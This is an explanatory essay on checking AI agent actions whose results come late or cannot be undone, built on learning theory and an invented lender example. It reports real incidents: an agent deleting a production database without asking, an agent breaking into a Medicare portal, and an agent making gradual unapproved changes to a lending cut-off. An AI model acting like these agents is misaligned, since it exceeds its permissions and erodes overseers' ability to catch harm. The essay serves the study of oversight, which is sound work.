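# Verifying AI actions whose consequences appear only late or cannot be undone

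## What makes an action hard to verify by its results

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, changing a database, sending a message or paying a bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt add in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents pursue complex goals with limited human oversight.

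People mostly judge an agent's actions by their results. This works for many actions, but not when the results take months or years to appear, when other causes also affect them, or when the harm is already permanent by the time anyone sees it. For example, if an agent sends a customer list to the wrong address, nobody can undo the disclosure, however quickly someone notices. Whoever is responsible for such an agent needs other grounds for allowing or refusing an action, often before it runs.

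### Checking before and checking after

The sequence of actions an agent takes on a task, usually many, together with what it observes after each one, is its *trajectory*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the environment once the agent has finished. In its example, a flight-booking agent's trajectory may end with a message that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An *outcome-based check* judges an action by results of this kind, observed after the agent took it.

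*Pre-execution review* judges a proposed action or plan before it takes effect. The agent stops at a *checkpoint*, where a person or a program can approve, change or refuse its next action. In a simple version from *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches an agent work in a simulated back office. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor receives the task, the list of tools, the steps so far and the pending action. It can let the agent continue or replace the pending action, but it can make only one replacement per run. It has to decide without knowing whether the agent will succeed. A needless intervention can ruin work that was going well, and it counts against the supervisor just as a missed mistake does. Checking the outcome instead would avoid this guesswork, but only after the action has happened.

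Either kind of check can look at one action or at the whole trajectory, and the results can differ. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an agent that caused a thirteen-hour outage by deleting and recreating a production environment to fix a problem. The article points out that a user might approve forty-seven operations one by one without seeing where they lead. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) explains that if an agent makes an unverified assumption at step two, the later steps build on it. Someone can correct a chatbot's sentence based on the same wrong assumption, but an agent may already have deleted a record or submitted a form.

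### Why people check outcomes by default

People can check an action by its outcome without understanding how the agent reasoned. For example, a programmer can run tests to see whether an agent repaired a program. Anthropic advises teams that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid solutions that the test's designers did not foresee.

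The same economy makes outcomes attractive for training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the outcome reward for a task $x$ and a final answer $y$ as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\},$$

which is 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the reasoning in between. Where a verifier exists, as it does in mathematics, coding and games, this is cheap and works at scale. The price is that a 0 or a 1 at the end does not reveal which step caused the success or the failure.

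*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting where the learner receives $n$ pairs $(\tau^{(i)}, R^{(i)})$, each a full trajectory $\tau$ with its result $R$. The trajectories show what happened at every step but don't label whether the step was correct. Any evidence about a single step therefore has to come from differences in $R$ between trajectories where the step was right and those where it was wrong. If $R$ takes two years to arrive, the learner has no evidence until then about whether any step was correct.

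Outcome checks also have a weakness unrelated to delay. A model can reach a correct answer from memory, through a spurious correlation, or by a chain of errors that happen to cancel. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls outcome-level evaluation a weak proxy for whether the process was under control. People still use outcome checks because they are simple and objective and make it possible to compare models.

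Supervisors cannot always judge an action by its results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, contrasts supervising outcomes with supervising process, which means judging whether each step is the right thing to do. Engineers had no record of very similar telescopes unfolding in space, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Ought describes gathering outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for policy, institutional planning and forecasts over years or decades.

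### Late results and permanent ones

Two properties make an action hard to verify by its results, and people often confuse them. *Outcome latency* is the time between an action and when someone can observe its relevant result. An action is *irreversible* if the people responsible cannot afterward restore the earlier state or an acceptable substitute.

The definition of latency specifies "relevant" results because earlier results can be misleading. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude spotted demand for specialty drinks, found suppliers and adjusted its stock, and at first it seemed to be succeeding. By the end of the month the machine had lost money because Claude had sold novelty metal cubes below cost and given steep discounts to employees who asked. The relevant result, profit, was clear only at the end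 of the month, although many other results had come in earlier.

Irreversibility depends on what "restore" means. *Restoration* brings back the exact earlier state. *Compensation*, such as a refund or a correction, leaves a difference that the people concerned accept. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, who sort agent actions into five reversibility classes, set three conditions for exact restoration:

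- someone has recorded the earlier state in full;
- whoever is to undo the action can already write that state back without another person's help;
- no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of everything the agent did may meet the recording condition but not the other two. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines irreversibility in nearly the same way as the definition above: an action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. It also distinguishes the agent's context, which an operator can always roll back by truncating it, from the state of the world, which is only partly recoverable. For example, restarting an agent from an earlier point does not bring back letters it has already mailed.

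*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues for describing undo in terms of consequences rather than commands. Reverting a file on one's own machine does not retract a release that went out to users, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has already copied.

Latency and irreversibility cause different problems. When a result is late, the information is missing until it arrives. When an action is irreversible, the information may be available immediately, but it can only help prevent the next failure, not repair this one. Faster evidence therefore helps with late results but is of limited use when the result is permanent. The two properties vary independently, so an action can have both, either one, or neither.

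| | Result appears quickly | Result appears late |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | An edit to a file with a saved earlier version | A loan approval rule (the rule, though not the loans) |
| **Irreversible** | A deleted record with no backup | A published secret that someone misuses years later |

A file edit is the easy case, because someone can open the file, see the mistake and restore the saved version. But restoring it may be safe only until someone else edits the file. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments on text files, when another person had edited the file after the agent, restoring the whole saved copy brought back the original bytes but erased that person's work.

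Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of Jeremy Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. A coding agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task and, without asking anyone, deleted a storage volume in nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and its latest backups. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old, and by his account the reservations made since then were gone. The loss was obvious almost immediately, but noticing it did not restore the bookings. Whether such a deletion can be undone depends on whether anyone else holds a copy of the data, which can't be determined from the command alone.

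The results of a loan approval rule appear late because borrowers default over months and years. A lender can withdraw the rule in a minute and apply the old one to the next applicant. But the loans already made are contracts and the money has been paid out, so the lender cannot call it back on the ground that its own rule was bad. The table therefore lists the rule as "reversible" only for what happens from the withdrawal onwards.

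Publishing a secret is the worst of the four cases. Suppose an agent posts a confidential manufacturing process on a public page. The company can delete the page, but people who read it still know the process, and Waghmare and Sufi state that no backup undoes a disclosure. A competitor may use the knowledge years later. The company would have no harm to observe until then, and could do little about it once it appeared.

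The severity of an action's harm is separate from whether the action can be reversed. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI (a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups), rates an action's stakes separately from its reversibility. It rates both separately from the agent's affordances, which are what its design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. A permanent action can be trivial, and one that is fully compensable can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. The paper lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. This is stricter than the definition used above, under which a payment that the recipient refunds in full would usually count as compensated.

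### A lender's agent

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate these distinctions. A consumer lender gives an AI agent three tasks.

The agent sets the cut-off score above which the lender approves a loan. The lender makes 1,000 loans a month and borrowers repay over 24 months, so the defaults on each month's loans appear over the following 24 months. Six months after the agent changes the cut-off, even the oldest loans made under the new one are only a quarter of the way through their term.

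The agent also sends letters to customers about arrears, interest rates and changes of terms, and a letter cannot be recalled once it is posted. If the agent wrongly tells 300 customers that they owe a late fee, the lender can apologise in a second letter and refund those who paid, which is acceptable compensation for most of them. Angry customers will call within days, but a customer who believed the letter and borrowed elsewhere to pay the fee may never call.

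Its remaining task is to delete the records of accounts closed more than seven years ago. The latency of this task depends on which result is being checked. The database confirms within a second that a record is gone, but whether anybody needed it may only become clear four years later, when a former customer disputes a debt. PocketOS noticed its loss at once because its customers used the data every day, but nobody uses the records of closed accounts that often.

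The tasks can also interfere with each other. The lender would use old repayment histories to work out whether a new approval rule resembles one that failed before. If an agent deletes them, as it is permitted to, it removes part of the evidence about its own rule, and a reviewer who looks only at the deletions has no reason to object.

### When the AI only advises

If the agent only recommends the approval rule and a credit manager signs it, the manager provides a useful check, but the defaults still take 24 months to appear. Advice therefore raises the same verification problem as action. One of Ought's own examples is a business decision advisor for trades, product launches and hiring.

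Advice adds a difficulty because people may not follow it exactly. The manager may lower the recommended cut-off a little, or apply it only in some branches. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the action a model recommends can differ from the one people approve and from the one they carry out. When the result is also late or has several causes, nobody can attribute it to the model alone. If defaults rise, the fault may lie in the advice, in the manager's change to it or in how the branches applied it.

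People may nonetheless be less wary of advice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students who used a general-purpose agent and found that the task framed as having the highest stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. Trust fell and demand for confirmation rose with a different task. The researchers suspect this was because that task was irreversible and visible to outsiders, but they are cautious because the tasks differed in several ways at once. If they are right, the lender's staff would check a letter closely before it went out but approve a recommended cut-off with little scrutiny, even though the cut-off affects far more money.

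### How rare irreversible actions are

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately. This method would probably classify a call that changed a loan approval rule as reversible, because the loans approved under that rule come later.

Even if the 0.8% figure for actions is taken at face value, a larger share of tasks includes an irreversible action. If irreversible calls fell evenly and independently (they surely don't, since some tasks consist almost entirely of them), a trajectory of 100 calls would contain at least one with probability $1-0.992^{100}$, or about 55%. Harm is also not proportional to the number of calls. At the same rate, 1,000 actions would include 8 irreversible ones. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a mistake costs €10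 in a reversible action and €10,000 in an irreversible one. If every action went wrong, the reversible ones would cost €9,920 and the irreversible ones €80,000, or 89% of the total.

### What can stand in for the result

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used in place of a late result, such as payments missed in the first three months in place of defaults over 24 months. In pre-execution review, a reviewer judges an action before it is taken. For advice that nobody can score yet, testers can ask questions whose answers they already know, or look for contradictions among the answers. Training on foresight rewards an agent for choices that a supervisor judges to be good before seeing their results. *Staged rollout* applies an action or a system to a small share of cases first and widens it only if no harm appears. Engineers can also change an action so that someone can undo it, compensate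 for it or cancel it during a waiting period.

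## How much harm can build up before feedback arrives

A late result is a small problem if the agent makes few decisions in the meantime and none of them matters much. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care instead about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. The AI can then make many mistakes without serious harm, because its developers can correct it before the mistakes add up.

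Low stakes also make training easier. Developers don't have to anticipate every tricky case, because they can train the AI on the cases that come up. When the cases change, the AI does badly for a while and then adapts. This assumes that no AI system can corrupt the training process or seize control of resources before developers retrain it.

### Christiano's definition

Christiano writes $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the inputs that the AI receives and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for its outputs, so $T$ is the number of decisions. He needs three more symbols:

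- $U_t(y)$ is the expected utility if the AI outputs $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned model would at every later step.
- $\rho$ is the most that one decision can cost, so $U_t(y)-U_t(y')\le\rho$ for any two outputs at any step.
- $k$ is the latency. Developers have time to train the AI on all data up to step $t$ before it makes decision $t+k$.

The goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve over $T$ decisions, where the $O$ hides a constant factor. The product $\rho k$ is the damage the AI can do before retraining, and the goal is only meaningful if that damage is small compared with everything at stake. The gap grows with $\sqrt{T}$ because the AI keeps making mistakes as it learns, but at a falling rate. The average gap per decision is $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, so it shrinks to a tenth when the number of decisions grows a hundredfold.

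Because $U_t$ assumes good behaviour afterwards, it can assign the whole loss from a disaster to the last step. Suppose a lender keeps three copies of its old records and its agent deletes them one by one. The first two deletions cause almost no loss, since an aligned agent would then keep at least one copy. The third loses the full value of the records, so $\rho$ has to be at least that large.

Why would retraining be enough? Write $y_t^*$ for the output of an aligned model at step $t$. If the AI outputs $y_t$ and is aligned from then on, its next output is $y_{t+1}^*$, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)=U_t(y_t)$. The total loss therefore splits into losses on single decisions:

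$$U_1(y_1^*)-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*)-U_t(y_t)\right].$$

No term on the right exceeds $\rho$, and if developers can compute $U_t$, they can train the AI to make the terms small. If the training problem were convex, so that every local minimum was also a global one, stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, would then keep the sum within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$. The problem isn't convex for neural networks, and Christiano has only a heuristic argument for that case. He says that if gradient descent misses the best solution, this limits the aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find.

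He also concedes that nobody can compute the real $U_t$, because the best decision may depend on facts that we get no feedback about for years. He settles for an AI that does as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what one can believe at the time, though perhaps not in every possible outcome.

For a loan approval rule, this concession covers most of the difficulty. Christiano's $k$ is the time needed to gather data and retrain, which could be days if developers could score decisions well immediately. A lender that can score a loan only by whether the borrower repaid it must wait for the repayments first, so its $k$ also includes the outcome latency.

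### What the delay costs the lender

All the figures in this example are invented. The lender makes 1,000 loans a month, which might come from about 50 applications a day. Suppose its agent picks a bad cut-off score, which loses an average of 20 dollars per decision compared with the best one, and the lender waits 365 days for a first year of results before changing it. By then the agent has made 18,250 decisions, at a cost of 365,000 dollars. Now suppose the lender expands and the agent decides 1,000 applications a day:

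$$1{,}000\times 365\times 20=7{,}300{,}000\ \text{dollars}.$$

The lender waits 365 days in both cases. But $k$ counts decisions, so an agent that works twenty times faster causes twenty times the loss before anyone has the results that would justify stopping it. Human loan officers naturally limit $k$ because they can read only so many applications in a day. An agent removes that limit even if it applies the same rule. If the harm is rare, even a year of results may not reveal it.

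The 20 dollars is an average, whereas $\rho$ is a maximum. If the lender can lose 5,000 dollars on one loan, $\rho k$ is about 1.8 billion dollars at the higher speed. The real loss would be far smaller, since no plausible rule is wrong about every applicant. But because one rule decides every application, the errors won't cancel out as they might among many loan officers.

At this speed, Christiano's bound is of little use to the lender. The loss from $T$ decisions can never exceed $\rho T$ anyway, and with a constant factor of 1, the bound of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $\rho T$ only when $T$ exceeds $k^2$. For $k=365{,}000$, that is about 133 billion decisions, which would take the lender about 365,000 years.

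### Learning with delayed feedback

Part of the trouble is that the bound is loose, and learning theory has tighter ones. In *online learning*, a learner makes a series of decisions and improves as results come in. Its *regret* is how much more the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how regret grows when results arrive some steps late. One of its examples is a web advertising system that has to choose ads for new users before it knows whether earlier users clicked.

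They first let the outcomes follow any pattern at all, including the worst one for the learner. Their method runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that has made a decision waits for its result, and in the meantime another copy makes the next decision. No copy ever has to act with a result missing, but each of them learns from only a share of the results. Suppose the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $f(n)$ after $n$ decisions without delay, and at most $G$ results are outstanding at any time. Then the regret with delay is at most

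$$(G+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{G+1}\right).$$

In many problems $f(n)$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$. A constant delay of $k$ decisions then gives a regret of about $\sqrt{kn}$, which is much less than $k\sqrt{n}$. If we again ignore constants, the lender's bound improves on the trivial one after a year instead of 365,000 years. After ten years, though, it is still about a third of the worst possible loss.

Delay does less damage if the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. The penalty is then only an addition to the ordinary regret:

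$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]\le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{base}}]+\sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the average loss from choosing option $i$ instead of the best option, and $G_i$ is the largest number of results outstanding for option $i$ at once. The lender's 7.3 million dollars is one such term, with $\Delta_i=20$ dollars and $G_i=365{,}000$. Like the lender, the algorithm keeps choosing the same option until a result for that option arrives. Each bad option adds a penalty, but the penalty doesn't keep growing in proportion to $n$, so the average loss per decision still goes to zero.

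Loans don't fit these assumptions well. A recession changes the distribution. The theorem also requires the delay to be independent of the outcome, but a lender learns of a month-three default in month three and cannot be sure of a good borrower until month 24. Joulani and colleagues have no proof that these penalties are unavoidable except when the learner sees what every option would have earned, so better methods may exist for other cases.

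### Why trial and error gives no guarantee where there are traps

Many real decisions can make later opportunities worse, whereas in standard online learning a bad decision causes an immediate loss but leaves later opportunities as good as before. A *trap* is a state from which nothing the agent does leads back to good results.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. An agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action $a$, but if it ever takes action $b$, it earns 0 forever. In another possible world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by acting, and its first action may trap it at 0. Whatever probabilities it uses to choose that action, in one of the worlds it has at least an even chance of being trapped.

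Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and resetting the world after each one, though nothing resets the lender's database after a bad deletion. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

One might hope that a more modest goal would be safe. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that only have to become optimal eventually. Write $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the value that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ for the value of the best policy after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

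$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This definition compares the agent with the best possible from its current position. An agent already in a trap therefore satisfies the definition if it does as well as it can from there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this goal is dangerous. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. Under that assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to cause it. They call an agent that has lost this ability incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to reach that point.

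The proof shows that such an agent can never permanently give up on any course of action. Suppose it stopped trying one after $n$ attempts. There is a computable world that looks exactly like the real one up to that point, but in which attempt $n+1$ brings maximal reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, which contradicts its guarantee, so it has to try again. If each attempt causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of avoiding it through $m$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, this falls below 1% within 500 attempts.

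The theorem concerns infinite time and agents that must be able to learn every computable world. It does not predict how an agent that runs on a language model will behave, because such an agent is not guaranteed to learn every computable world and starts with a lot of knowledge about which actions are dangerous. The theorem does rule out a safety guarantee for an agent that starts without such knowledge and learns only from results. Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it, even if that leaves some questions unanswered.

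### What asking a mentor restores

An agent can get the missing knowledge by asking someone who already has it. In Kosoy's setting, the agent may hand any decision to an advisor, whose action then takes effect while the agent watches. Kosoy requires only that the advisor never take an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state they choose a long-term optimal action with probability above some $\epsilon$. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It acts on its own only if the advisor might have taken the same action under every hypothesis the agent still takes seriously. Since the advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, such an action is safe unless the agent has wrongly ruled out the true hypothesis.

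Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so the agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret on a scale from 0 to 1 satisfies

$$\text{Reg}(\gamma)\le C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent looks 16 times further ahead, the regret bound halves while the number of delegations only doubles. The price is in the other factors. $C$ is a constant, and $\Xi$ contains $N^{3/2}$, which is 1,000 for a list of 100 hypotheses. If $C$ is about 1, the bound then means nothing until the agent looks more than a trillion steps ahead. The proof also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

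Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations and policies. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, so a serious medical error counts. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, and they multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. A small average risk is no comfort here: an agent that avoids catastrophe with a probability of 99.9% per decision has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions. Their regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, minus the agent's:

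$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$. The agent never observes the payoffs. It learns only by asking the mentor, so the theory doesn't depend on results arriving at all, whether early or late.

Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's action for situation $x'$ in situation $x$, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most $L\lVert x-x'\rVert$, a constant times the distance between them.

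Even so, occasional questions are not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks must therefore guess in most sections.

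They recover a guarantee by assuming that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class is simple enough to learn. They measure its complexity by a dimension $d$, which reflects how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can produce. For one of their two measures, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places, and $\sigma$ expresses how evenly they spread. With two possible actions and situations that $n$ features describe, the expected regret is at most a constant times

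$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\log T}{T^{1/(2n+1)}},$$

and the expected number of questions is at most a constant times

$$T^{1-1/(4n+2)}\left(D^n+\frac{d\log T}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two situations. Regret goes to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks. The algorithm mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far. It also asks at random now and then, and it always asks if the present situation is far from every situation in which the mentor chose the action that it is about to take.

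The number of features determines whether this helps in practice. Over a million decisions with one feature, $T^{1-1/(4n+2)}$ is 100,000, or one question for every ten decisions. With ten features, which is few for a loan application, it is about 720,000. These are upper bounds with the other factors left out, so an actual agent might ask less often, but the theorem does not show that a lender would need fewer credit managers.

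### If the mentor cannot foresee the harm either

The guarantees for asking a mentor depend on how safe the mentor is. Kosoy assumes that the advisor avoids traps. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's performance, so the target is easy to meet if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the mentor avoids catastrophe in 99.99% of decisions. The chance that they avoid it in all of 365,000 decisions is less than one in a trillion, so the agent's regret is never noticeably above zero, even if the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, it may be better to avoid the use altogether.

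Such mentors are hard to find when results come late. The lender's credit manager has not seen the defaults under a new kind of rule either. The manager knows how earlier rules turned out, but that helps only as far as the new rule resembles them.

A mentor can still protect an agent from dangers that the mentor doesn't recognise. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops deferring to them. The researchers note that a person may never carry out a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger.

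This protection depends on the mentor choosing the action, and is lost if the mentor only approves or refuses the agent's proposals. The credit manager will probably stay close to values the lender has used before when setting the cut-off, but may sign off on an agent's unusual cut-offs for forty branches if they come with a sensible explanation. Cohen and colleagues prefer a mentor who blocks single actions, because this interferes less with an agent that is doing well, but only if the mentor reliably recognises risky actions as they arise.

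### Harm that nobody notices

So far the only delay has been the wait for a result to exist. Someone also has to notice the result, tell the people who can act on it, and get the correction made. If an agent makes $r$ decisions a day and each $d$ is a number of days, then

$$k=r\,(d_{\text{result}}+d_{\text{notice}}+d_{\text{report}}+d_{\text{correct}}).$$

In a 2026 incident in Australia, the result existed immediately, but the other delays added up to three months. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards OpenAI usually puts on its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from government emails and text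 messages.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review that spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed the agency at an address for security tips from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the government would investigate why the agency's own systems had not detected the breach, and that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in notifying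 the government.

The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But the portal stayed online for 88 days with a weakness that anyone else could have found. Most of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI presumably had a log of the agent's actions from the first day, and a quicker search would have found the breach sooner. The lender can't shorten its delay by searching its files, because the defaults haven't happened yet.

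### Many small steps

Christiano himself argues that a small $\rho k$ is not enough to make an AI safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI there could not take over in a single surprise move, but it could still do enormous damage through a thousand small changes if people could not understand what it was doing.

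The regret bound holds only for an AI that trains on the right $U_t$, so it doesn't help here. Retraining removes only the errors that affect the training signal. If the signal leaves out some kind of harm, the AI keeps causing it after every round of retraining, and may cause more of it if that improves its score. The loss can then grow in proportion to $T$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the lender's agent lowers the cut-off by one point a week. Each change affects early arrears by less than their normal monthly variation, so a manager who compares each month with the previous one approves every change. After two years the cut-off is 104 points lower, and the lender is lending to people it would once have refused without hesitation, although nobody decided that it should.

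## Why results can mislead even once they are in

Suppose the lender waits 24 months after its agent changes the cut-off, and 7% of the new borrowers default, compared with 5% under the old rule. (All figures about the lender in this section are invented.) The lender still doesn't know whether the new rule was a mistake. If unemployment rose in the meantime, 8% might have defaulted under the old rule.

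The effect of an action is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If $Y_1$ is the result of a case when the agent acts and $Y_0$ is the result when it doesn't, the effect is $Y_1-Y_0$, but nobody can observe both for the same case. Every outcome-based check therefore includes a guess about the missing result, often an unstated one. For example, a manager who judges a new lending rule by comparing this year's defaults with last year's assumes that the old rule would have led to as many defaults this year as it did last year.

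The most reliable way to estimate the missing term is to randomise. If the lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule applies, both groups face the same economy, and the difference between their default rates estimates the average effect of the new rule. When randomising isn't possible, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, in which cases received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. If they can't find one, they use *causal adjustment*, which compares cases that received different decisions but are alike in every recorded respect.

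### No results for refused cases

A lender sees repayments only from the people it lends to. Suppose the agent approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them, or 5%, default. Nobody knows how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. If a repaid loan earns the lender 300 dollars and a default costs it 3,000, two very different situations fit the same record:

| | The 400 would default at 20% | The 400 would default at 5% |
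|---|---|---|
| Defaults on record | 30 | 30 |
| Defaults avoided by refusing | 80 | 20 |
| Good customers refused | 320 | 380 |
| Effect of the refusals on profit | +144,000 dollars | −54,000 dollars |

If the rate is 20%, the rule correctly screens out riskier people. If it is 5%, the people the agent refuses are no riskier than the people it approves, and refusing them loses money.

The *selective labels* problem arises when a decision determines which results anyone gets to see. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that this matters when an AI system is meant to support or replace human decisions, because the data for evaluating the system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

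People also base decisions on information that isn't in the data. Suppose a judge releases young defendants only if their relatives come to court and promise to look after them. The released defendants do well, but the files don't mention the relatives, so a model trained on those files will predict that young defendants in general are safe to release.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method, *contraction*, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose the lender still employs loan officers and gives them applications at random. Officer A approves 900 of 1,000 applicants. Officer B approves 600 of another 1,000, and 42 of those default. To test a model, the lender has it refuse the 300 of A's 900 borrowers it rates riskiest, which leaves 600, the same number that B approved. The lender already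 knows which of these 600 defaulted. If 30 did, the model did better than B at the same approval rate. But the lender learns nothing about the 100 people A refused, and it cannot test a model that would approve more people than A did. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used similar variation, the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, to study bail. A jailed defendant cannot commit a new crime or miss a court date, so nobody can tell directly whether the judge was right to jail them. In one policy simulation, decisions based on an algorithm's risk predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. No judge followed the algorithm, so these figures are estimates of what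 would have happened if judges had.

The lender loses this kind of evidence when one agent replaces its loan officers. The agent applies a single cut-off to everyone, so the lender can no longer compare the agent's results with those of a more lenient officer. The loan officers' old records can help for a while, but they become less useful as the applicants and the economy change.

Causal adjustment would estimate the missing results from approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. If the agent refuses everyone below a score of 600, there are no such applicants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection bias often fail for selective labels, even if the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. It proposes filling in missing results where experts consistently agree. If every experienced loan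 officer would refuse a certain kind of applicant, the lender could count such applicants as defaults. The filled-in results can only be as accurate as the experts' judgment, and they would preserve any prejudice the experts share.

Randomising works better. Suppose the lender approves a random 5% of the applicants whom the agent would refuse, which is 20 people out of the 400. Let $p_i$ be applicant $i$'s chance of approval, and let $D_i$ be 1 if they default and 0 if they repay. The lender can then estimate how many of all 1,000 applicants would default:

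$$\hat{D}=\sum_{i\ \text{approved}}\frac{D_i}{p_i}.$$

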